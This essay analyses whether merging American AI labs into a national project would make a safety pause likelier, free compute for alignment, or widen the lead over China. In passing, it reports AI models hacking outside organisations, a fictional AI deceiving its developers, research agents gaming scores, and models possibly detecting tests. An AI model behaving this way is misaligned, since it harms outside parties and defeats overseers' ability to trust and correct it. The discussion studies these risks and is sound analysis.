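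How cautious a government project must be to be more likely to pause than five separate labs depends heavily on how cautious the labs are. If each lab would independently pause with probability 0.95, all five would pause with probability 0.77, and the government would have to be very cautious to do better. If each would pause with probability 0.5, all five would pause with probability only 0.03, and almost any government would do better.

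The weakest assumption is that the labs decide independently. They read the same research and hear about the same accidents, so their decisions should be correlated. In the extreme case, a warning convinces either every lab or none. All five then stop with probability 0.8, and a merger makes a pause more likely only if the state is more cautious than the labs. In a milder case, half of all warnings are clear enough that every lab stops, and the other half are ambiguous, so each lab independently stops with probability 0.6. Each lab's overall probability of stopping is still 0.8, but the chance that all five stop is about 0.54.

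One lab's decision to pause can also make another less likely to pause. When four labs stop, the fifth has an especially good chance to get ahead by continuing. Suppose that exactly one of the five labs holds out on every occasion, and that they take turns. Each lab still pauses four times out of five, as before, but the five never all pause together.

The 0.8 might not last, either. If a lab would gain as much from a full pause as it would lose by stopping while another carried on, it should stop only if the other four are more likely than not to all stop too. At 0.8 each, the chance of that is 0.41, so the lab has a reason to become less cautious, and so do the others once they realise this.

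This comparison counts anything short of a full pause as a failure, which is too harsh. Suppose the other four labs trail the leader by two, three, four and five months. If the leader stops, the frontier stands still until the first lab that kept training catches up. Averaged over which labs pause, the frontier stands still for about 3.5 of the six months. A single project would need to pause with probability 0.58 to match that. But the lab that ends the standstill is always one that didn't want to pause, so a month gained this way is worth less than a month in which everyone has stopped. On these numbers, a fair threshold for the government project's probability of pausing is between 0.33 and 0.58.

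If the government could reliably enforce an order to halt, merging the labs would make a pause only slightly more likely. For example, if an official has a 0.5 chance of ordering a halt, and each of the five labs would independently obey with probability 0.98, the chance that they all stop is about 0.45. If the same official ran a single project, the chance would be 0.5.

It also matters who runs the project. If the heads of the five labs became its board and decided by majority vote, and each still favoured a pause with probability 0.8, the board would vote to pause with probability 0.94. The probability is 0.33 for five separate companies, where one holdout can prevent a pause. This is the strongest form of the coordination argument, but it requires the state to leave the decision with people about as cautious as the labs' present leaders.

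### What the labs did without a merger

Labs have held back several times, usually briefly, while others carried on, so a crude version of the argument, that no lab will ever stop alone, is false.

TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, decided in the summer of 2022 not to release the first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything he had seen, because he worried about setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic later pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and hoped that competitors would feel pressure to do the same.

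In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Under the new policy, Semafor reported that month, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had in effect accepted the coordination argument. In June it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, a pledge that *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, says it will never have to keep. That forecast may be right, but the pledge is the sensible one to make in an assurance game, and it would work if all five labs made it and could check on one another.

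In practice, Anthropic was more willing to give up a lead than its policy suggests. It held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI's pauses came after an accident. In July it disclosed that its own AI had broken into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. In August it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported at the time. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, saying it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI also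 paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that the engineers could help secure its systems, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* gives the figure).

OpenAI described this difficulty in a 30 November essay by Brockman and Sam Altman. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious labs don't fall behind, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). A company that wants rules for its competitors has some reason to exaggerate how much caution hurts it. Still, OpenAI did pause, and it says it did so without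 knowing what the others would do, which is lab A's position.

In an essay published the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no security incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, that the time would go into better security and alignment, and that he would extend it if progress by January didn't satisfy him. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile round-up of reactions to the essay, adds that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. It also now waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei doesn't regard any of this as a pause. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI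 development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first.

The Tech Trenches blogger asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, since nobody else saw the original date or will see when training starts. The company had already told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. The blogger concedes that something probably was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic, which is a problem for coordination because a rival willing to match the delay couldn't confirm it until it was over.

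Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI reports that METR estimated the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. If that's right, a lab that loses six weeks of progress today loses about as much as it made in 12 weeks a year ago. But Anthropic would lose less than that by putting off pretraining for six weeks, because it can go on improving the models it already has.

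Meanwhile, the other labs kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the month in which OpenAI paused. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which was about when Anthropic would have started pretraining. Releases are a poor guide to what a company is training, and Google may have taken precautions that it didn't announce, but the dates show that there was no general halt.

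The summer of 2026 was also a fair test of whether labs react alike to the same warning. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, and it's hard to think of a better common warning short of a disaster. The labs that held something back in response held back different things, in different weeks. That looks more like labs deciding independently than like a case where they all stop or none do. But this was only one summer, and none of the break-ins killed anyone. A much worse accident might stop all the labs in a day. We also don't know how a single director would have responded to the same four warnings.

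### Chips that cost money either way

A lab's decision to pause also depends on what it has promised to pay. An opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, argues that Anthropic should not sell shares to the public until Congress sets up licensing for frontier AI. It cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of that. The non-cancellable part is roughly $414 billion, or $41 billion a year if the payments are spread evenly, which is a little less than the company's annualized revenue in May 2026.

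The writer thinks that these commitments, together with quarterly guidance to shareholders, give the company a strong incentive against any pause, even one its own safety researchers might recommend. This seems generally right, but the pressure depends on what the lab stops. If Anthropic only delays training, it can use the chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. If it stops selling its best model or using it internally, it has to pay $41 billion a year with less revenue.

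Investors didn't punish the November delay, but this is weak evidence that they would tolerate a pause. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, and its shares closed up 15.9 per cent 11 days later, on the day of Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking MSCI's global indexes had to buy the shares that day, because the index provider was about to include the company. Products had also kept coming out on schedule until then, so shareholders had lost very little. Investors might react differently to a six-month halt to sales.

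The project would inherit the contracts, but the state could bear the cost of idle chips more easily than a company that reports earnings every quarter. Six months of Anthropic's non-cancellable payments would come to about $21 billion, which is not a large sum for the Treasury. Under the design that Harris and Harris propose, however, private investors would still fund capabilities work and earn a return from it, so they would have much the same reason to object to a pause as Anthropic's shareholders do now. The Common Dreams article suggests a licence that would let public officials order a pause that no such contract could override.

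### A pause first, and a merger afterwards

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, is the most detailed story in which American labs both pause and merge. It follows OpenBrain, a company that leads the world in AI, two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain's research depends on a system called Agent-4, and the company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 until they understand its behavior. OpenBrain's leaders are interested in doing this, but the evidence is circumstantial and they fear handing the lead to China.

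In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House, already nervous, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee hears both sides, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and within three years misaligned AI has killed nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down.

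After that vote, the committee leaves Agent-4 running but cuts the shared memory that half a million copies have been using to coordinate. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies about their earlier work and catch them telling contradictory lies. That evidence is enough to get Agent-4 shut down. The company goes back to older models and builds Safer-1, a more transparent system whose reasoning people can read. But Safer-1 multiplies the pace of AI research by only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

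The merger does not happen until November, after OpenBrain has spent a month training a weaker model than the one it had. DeepCent is closing in, and OpenBrain needs a way to protect its lead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. This works because the other companies' leaders have agreed to bring no lawsuits and accept token payments in return for a place in the new project. By December OpenBrain and DeepCent still end up with systems of similar ability, but the extra compute slowly restores OpenBrain's lead by February 2028.

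In *AI 2027*, a committee that controls one company decides to pause while five other American companies are still free to train what they like, so the merger doesn't cause the pause. Those companies hardly come into the argument, because *AI 2027* imagines most of OpenBrain's competitors starting three to nine months behind. Fear of China nearly prevents the pause, and merging the American labs beforehand would not have removed that fear. The merger does help OpenBrain recover from the pause. A lab with a comfortable domestic lead may be able to stop without a merger, but a lab two months ahead, like lab A, can't do so for long.

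The two endings also show that a single committee could switch between pausing and racing if just two members changed their votes. Six separate companies would be unlikely to stop together, but it would be equally unlikely for two votes to change what all six do.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend the slowdown ending. They wrote the racing ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way people could remain in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down was better than racing, but they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. Citing the story in favour of a merger therefore goes beyond what they claim, and the story is only an example of how things might go.

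### Rivals inside the building

After the fictional merger, chief executives and officials share power in a group full of big egos and conflicts, and some of them daydream about taking over the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation calls a rough note, raises the more ordinary concern that teams inside a single project might still race one another. Forethought concludes that one project would mean less racing between Western developers, but maybe not much less, since regulation could also reduce competition between separate companies.

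If the project kept the old OpenAI and Anthropic staff as separate teams, they could easily keep racing. Each would want the next big allocation of chips, and each would have a reason to tell the director that its own model was fine. Still, the director could stop both teams at the same time, which nobody can do with two companies. Forethought's point therefore weakens the hope that a merged project would be calm more than it weakens the claim that one decision could halt the project. But a director who hears only reassuring reports may never make that decision.

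Competition can also reward safety. Forethought suggests it might give rivals reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible, and to build safer products, so far as customers want them and can tell the difference. Nobody has measured whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to cut corners, and Forethought doesn't claim to know.

Some evidence suggests that labs copy one another's caution. After Anthropic published its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar ones. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. On 30 November OpenAI promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word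 of a text, as a possible basis for shared limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but notes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures. A merged project would have no domestic competitor to influence in this way.

The commentator thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, which pushes the other labs to race too. He thinks this is a poor trade because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. He also points out that a lab can set an example from second place. If he's right, Anthropic could give up much more than six weeks of its lead without a merger and keep whatever good influence it has.

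## Could the merged compute be turned to alignment?

If labs A and B stopped racing, the project could redirect the chips they had set aside for their next models to alignment research. How much that would help depends on how many chips the project's director could reassign and whether alignment researchers are short of chips.

### What the chips do now

Labs use compute in three main ways. Training runs build new models, first by pretraining on huge amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Experiments are smaller runs that test an idea before a lab commits to a big run. Serving, or inference, means running finished models for customers. Labs now also run their own models to do research, which blurs these categories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher there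 used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. The research organisation's AI agents put in 3.1 working days for every day worked by its human staff.

Outsiders don't know how the total compute is divided. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that ten current and former employees claimed in February that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment. Both sides could be right, since "long-term research" can include a lot of work on making language models more capable.

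A director who wanted chips for alignment would first take those reserved for the next training run, because a pause would free them without customers noticing. The director would then take chips used for experiments on new capabilities, and finally those serving customers. But freed chips don't automatically go to alignment. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI told researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, the allocation of GPUs to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that the total allocation for the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2 per cent.

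The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats OpenAI's restriction on Astra as a test of what a safety restriction achieves in a company willing to impose it. That is a little unfair, because the restriction was meant to contain Astra and cut work on it by more than half. Still, a director who halted the biggest training run and gave no other orders should expect the project's teams to use the chips to improve smaller models.

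### Why chips aren't interchangeable

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which made up around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, according to *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Software written for Nvidia's chips runs badly or not at all on TPUs until engineers adapt it. Nvidia's own machines also differ in memory. The newer systems link 72 chips with 14 or 20 terabytes between them, while the older eight-chip servers have between 0.6 and 1.4, according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a forum comment written when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship. Serving a very large model therefore costs more on the older machines. The supply of newer machines has presumably grown since then, but the older ones still have the same memory.

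These differences would hamper a single enormous training run more than they would hamper alignment research, much of which consists of small experiments that fit on old servers. But lab A wants to find out why its newest model is behaving strangely, and that requires machines that can hold the model and that spies can't easily reach. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. If a merged project did the same, it might have plenty of chips in total but too few secure ones for the most important experiments, at least until it built more. The fall in Astra work after OpenAI tightened its rules suggests this could happen.

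### Who would pay the bills

If the project kept serving customers with its existing models, it would keep most of their money for a while, but some would eventually leave for foreign models as those improved. Taking chips away from customers would cost more. If the project gave a third of Anthropic's serving capacity to alignment, and revenue fell in proportion, it would lose about $16 billion a year, based on the company's annualized revenue of $47 billion in May 2026.

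Investors would be unlikely to cover the loss. They already fund OpenAI, which doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, but presumably because they expect better models to sell. Under Harris and Harris's proposal, public money pays for research on controlling AI, so the government would cover the loss, and Congress would have to keep approving the money while businesses that had lost their AI service complained to their representatives. Taking chips only from training would avoid most of this, which is another reason to start there.

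### From 6 per cent to a third

The best recent figure for the share of compute a lab gives to safety comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent.

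Suppose two labs each have 100 units of research compute and use 6 of them for safety, or 12 in total. A merged project that put a third of its 200 units into safety would use 67, about 5.6 times as much. In a six-month pause, it would use as much safety compute as the two labs would in almost three years at their present rate. If it stopped all capabilities work during the pause and put all its research compute into safety, it would use nearly 17 times as much as the two labs do now.

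Without a pause, the same merger could speed up frontier AI development. The project would still have 133 units for capabilities, compared with the 94 that A had on its own, and it would no longer duplicate work between two rivals. The effect would be larger with more labs. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much as it has now. Two-thirds of that is still about three times what the largest lab has today. The project could therefore keep a promise to devote a third of its compute to safety and still move faster than any lab does now.

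The multiple of 5.6 is based on one company's estimate of its spending in a single week, and it assumes that the other labs spend the same share. It also counts only research compute. If research takes half of a lab's chips and customers take the rest, safety gets 3 per cent of the total, and a third of all compute would be 11 times as much. Progress would not necessarily grow in proportion to compute. If it grew with the square root of compute, which is only a guess, the project would make about 2.4 times as much progress with 5.6 times the compute.

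The share of compute spent on safety also depends on what counts as safety. OpenAI's new monitoring, which reads a model's step-by-step reasoning and can stop a run, adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the inference it covers, The Next Web reports. A project that ran only monitored inference would spend a sixth of its chips on the monitoring, which is halfway to a third. This would make accidents less likely, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to align a model.

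OpenAI's experience shows how loose a pledge of compute for alignment can be. In July 2023 it promised 20 per cent of the compute it then had to a team called Superalignment, set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had disbanded the team within a year. Half a dozen sources told the magazine that OpenAI never provided the 20 per cent and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20 per cent for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* (2024). A company can meet that version partly by counting work it already does. The original pledge was weak in a different way, because a fixed amount of compute equal to 20 per cent of a lab's 2023 total would be only 5 per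 cent once the total quadrupled.

### Work that needs very few chips

The Superalignment team asked for chips and did not get them, so a shortage of compute has held back some alignment research. Other alignment work may need little compute, as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) suggests. The paper tested whether AI agents could find ways to train common faults out of a model. The work came mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

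They picked ten faults that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, where a disguised harmful request gets an answer
- prompt injection, where the model obeys instructions hidden in data it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants
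- concealing uncertainty

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI system then checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could build on it.

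A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 scored one half. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

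For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

This comparison favours the agents. The people had one attempt each and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck will have raised it. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, which may reflect the difficulty of designing a method without seeing any scores as much as the people's ability. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they say researchers at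 the leading labs, with more time and better incentives, might have done better.

They trained and scored 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, that is about 800 hours of training, or a month on one GPU, not counting the compute for the agents and the tests. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full 48-hour run with five of them came to less than $1,000, which a lab could pay without a merger.

On the other hand, agents this cheap let a project use chips to do researchers' work. Chen and colleagues say that human researchers' time still limits this sort of work, and a project with hundreds of thousands of spare GPUs could run a very large number of agents at once. This seems to me the best argument that merged compute would help alignment. The argument is weaker if extra agents mostly repeat one another, and there are signs that they do. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98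 per cent used the same basic approach.

### Who checks the answers

The experiment worked because people had already built the tests. When the agents optimised against a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so people had to choose several good ones first. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research, that the tests only approximate how a model behaves in use, and that they didn't check whether the gains survive heavy further training. New or rare faults have no tests. Other faults may show up only when an agent works for days, and the long experiments needed to study them would use far more compute than half an hour on one GPU.

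Cheating could also become a bigger problem. The researchers caught it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly when agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by luck, but these agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The plan ends with an estimate of the chance that the new system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. They argue that, mainly because the work is hard to check, this estimate could be persuasive and badly wrong even if no agent meant to deceive anyone. Some of the necessary judgements, such as how much a good score on an honesty test reveals about a much more powerful system in the real world, have no clear standard of success, and people make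 consistent errors in them. When agents are trained to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain also tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Combining the evidence is also hard, because the experiments' errors may not be independent. Suppose five experiments all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five mislead is about 1 in 3,000. But if all five rely on the assumption that the model can't tell when it is being tested, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance is at least 1 in 10. A project with 5.6 times the compute could run 28 experiments, but if they all relied on that assumption, the risk would still be at least 1 in 10.

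Bowkis and colleagues give examples of AI systems making such errors, but they don't measure how often reviewers miss them in alignment research, and human research has unnoticed errors too. Their point that alignment lacks safe feedback is harder to answer. In most sciences a mistake shows up when a later experiment fails, but in alignment that experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Chen and colleagues largely agree. They chose their ten faults partly because fixed tests, rather than people's judgement, decide whether a fix works.

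If people who can judge alignment evidence carefully are scarcer than chips, moving staff to alignment may matter more than giving it a larger share of compute. Mathur reports that by 30 November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and said it was moving more than 100 more. The announcement doesn't give numbers for each area, so it's unclear how many of them will check safety assessments rather than, for example, fix security holes. A good pretraining engineer also doesn't become a good judge of alignment evidence in six weeks. A merged project could move staff this way across every lab at once, and a pause would give them time to learn.

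The project could also use the labs' models to check one another. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share mistakes, so a model with different training, such as Gemini or GPT, would be a better check on Claude's safety assessment than another copy of Claude. Separate labs can already do some of this, but they are reluctant to show rivals their unreleased systems. The advantage would last only as long as the project kept several families of models, and a director trying to save money or time would be tempted to keep just one.

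## Would a merger lengthen the American lead over China?

Unless China paused too, a merged project could pause only while its lead over China lasted, and merging the labs would itself change that lead. Forethought points out that speeding up American AI development could, paradoxically, reduce racing, because a country that is further ahead can slow down later without being overtaken. On this view, someone who wants a slowdown might want the merged project to move fast at first.

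Forethought wants to slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens people's survival and safety work is especially valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but explains why time might be more useful at that stage. What researchers learn from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the alignment research themselves. Three months with a very capable model might therefore teach researchers more than six months with today's. The plan works only if the project gains the time and uses it for safety work.

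### Adding up the months

Suppose the goal is an AI system that can do everything a good AI researcher does. Each country has some work left, measured in months at today's pace, and a country working at today's pace has a rate of 1. Then:

Lead = (China's remaining work ÷ China's rate) − (US remaining work ÷ US rate) − merger delay

Suppose that, at today's pace, China has 12 months of work left and the United States has 10, a lead of two months. If a merger raises the American pace to 1.5 times today's, the United States finishes in 6.7 months and its lead grows to 5.3. But China may start a crash programme of its own. If that raises its pace to 1.3 times today's, it finishes in 9.2 months and the American lead falls to 2.6. If legal disputes and moving engineers also delay American work by three months, China finishes about two weeks before the United States.

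I made these numbers up, but they show a problem that doesn't depend on the exact figures. A merger that raises the rate of progress to 1.5 times its previous level saves a third of the remaining time. With nine months of work left, it saves three months, which is as long as the delay it causes. If Washington merged the labs any later than that, it would shorten the American lead even if China did nothing. This could easily happen, because the most likely trigger for a merger is a shock, and a shock may well come late.

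The other problem is that a slowdown depends on when China finishes as well as on the size of the American lead. With the Chinese crash programme and no merger delay, the lead is 2.6 months, compared with 2 without a merger, but China finishes in month 9.2 instead of month 12. The project has about two and a half more weeks in which to pause, but a second country has the same system nearly three months sooner.

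### Seven months, give or take

The gap seems to be longer than two months. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Berg and Ho's estimate of a national project's compute, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, close to the 144.9 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini, which came out about seven and a half months earlier.

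The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result in April 2026, when it tested a newer Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). CAISI also thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder reports that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, and it suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. Kyle Chan told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that China's top models lag by "several months or more".

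Stanford University's 2026 AI Index contradicts all of them. According to Business Today (2026), it found that the gap has "effectively closed", with models from the two countries trading the lead several times since early 2025 and Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the gap in percentages, because a small difference in score can take a long time to make up. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 5 per cent below GPT-5.2, which came out in the same month, but was more than seven months behind. That wouldn't explain how Chinese models could have taken the lead, so the two organisations must also be testing different things.

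The gap may have narrowed this year. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many of the strongest open models in 2025 were Chinese, and if that is still true, China is probably less than seven months behind. But these comparisons mostly cover publicly available models. Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months, so an American lab's private lead can be longer than its public one, though a Chinese lab could be withholding a model too.

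In the hypothetical case, if the United States started seven months ahead, it would have ten months of work left and China would have 17.

| Case | Lead if it starts at 2 months | Lead if it starts at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Merger, US rate 1.5 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Merger with a three-month delay | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Merger, China's rate 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Merger with delay, China's rate 1.3 | −0.4 | 3.4 |

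If the American lead starts at seven months and the merger provokes a Chinese crash programme, the United States ends up worse off than if it hadn't merged, even if merging causes no delay. A longer lead means China has more work left to do, so it saves more time by speeding up. China would need to speed up by about 24 per cent to cancel the gain from the merger, compared with 38 per cent when the lead starts at two months. If merging causes a three-month delay, 2 or 3 per cent would be enough in either case.

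### What pooling the chips would buy

The rate of 1.5 needs some support. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took and 500 times as many as the largest model that existed when they wrote.

Berg and Ho reached the figure in two ways. In the first, the government spends about $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of national income as Apollo at its peak. Computing per dollar rises 30 per cent a year, and the project uses its chips for a 100-day run at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, which gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. In the second, they extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers and assume that nearly all the chips go into one run. This gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and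 about 3 × 10^29 operations. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City uses on average. They think this is feasible because the country already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas generation in 2027, and the Defense Production Act could move the project's orders to the front of the queue.

The two routes give similar results because American companies were already on course to buy about as many chips as an Apollo-sized budget would pay for. The project's advantage would therefore come mostly from pooling the chips. Berg and Ho think the full project would put training compute about two years ahead of its usual growth, and that consolidation alone, without new money, would put it about one year ahead.

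No such project began in 2025, and nothing publicly known has come close to that size since. The largest training run in Epoch AI's data on models released up to December 2025 is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 operations, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative. That is 400 times smaller than Berg and Ho's run. GPT-5 seems to have used less compute than Grok 3, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI gives no figure for most of the newest models, so a company may have done a much larger run without disclosing it. A project that started now would have one year to meet the 2027 date instead of nearly two and a half. It could take over chips the companies have bought in the meantime, but they are spread across many sites. The two campuses Berg and Ho discuss were planned at 3.4 and 4.5 gigawatts, so neither would be large enough alone.

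Berg and Ho say they are neither predicting nor recommending a national project. They doubt that scaling up so quickly would go smoothly, because engineers need to do smaller test runs first, and these take time however many chips are available. GPT-4.5 took longer and far more work than its developers expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

It's also unclear how much the extra compute would lengthen the lead. Berg and Ho assume that America's share of the world's AI compute will stay roughly constant, but they don't say what it is. *AI 2027* gives shares for its fictional companies, but these aren't measurements. The compute used for each country's models is a rough guide. Grok 4 used over 30 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, if both speculative estimates are right, while GPT-5 used only about four times as much.

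Yet American labs have sometimes gained little from their extra compute. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and Alibaba released a smaller Qwen3 model trained with about a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. The Qwen3 model scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index, against 147.4 for Grok 4. That is roughly the gap between o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day. One pair of models doesn't prove much, and xAI may have used its compute wastefully, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt that four or five times the compute would put America a year further ahead.

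If the rate of progress grows with the square root of compute, as guessed earlier for alignment research, four to five times the compute would roughly double the American rate. Forethought expects a centralised project to lose some of this to bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. The result might be 1.5 times the current rate, but 1.2 seems reasonable too. At 1.2, the merger saves only 1.7 of the ten months, and a three-month delay would more than cancel this gain.

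A merger may set research back by more than three months. The fight over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which involved one company and no transfer of ownership, began in March and was still in the courts in late November. Research would continue during a merger, but six months at half speed would also lose three months of progress.

### Would China speed up?

The evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence is thin. Chan says Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Their national plans focus on using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They add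 that the United States doesn't always behave like a country in a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

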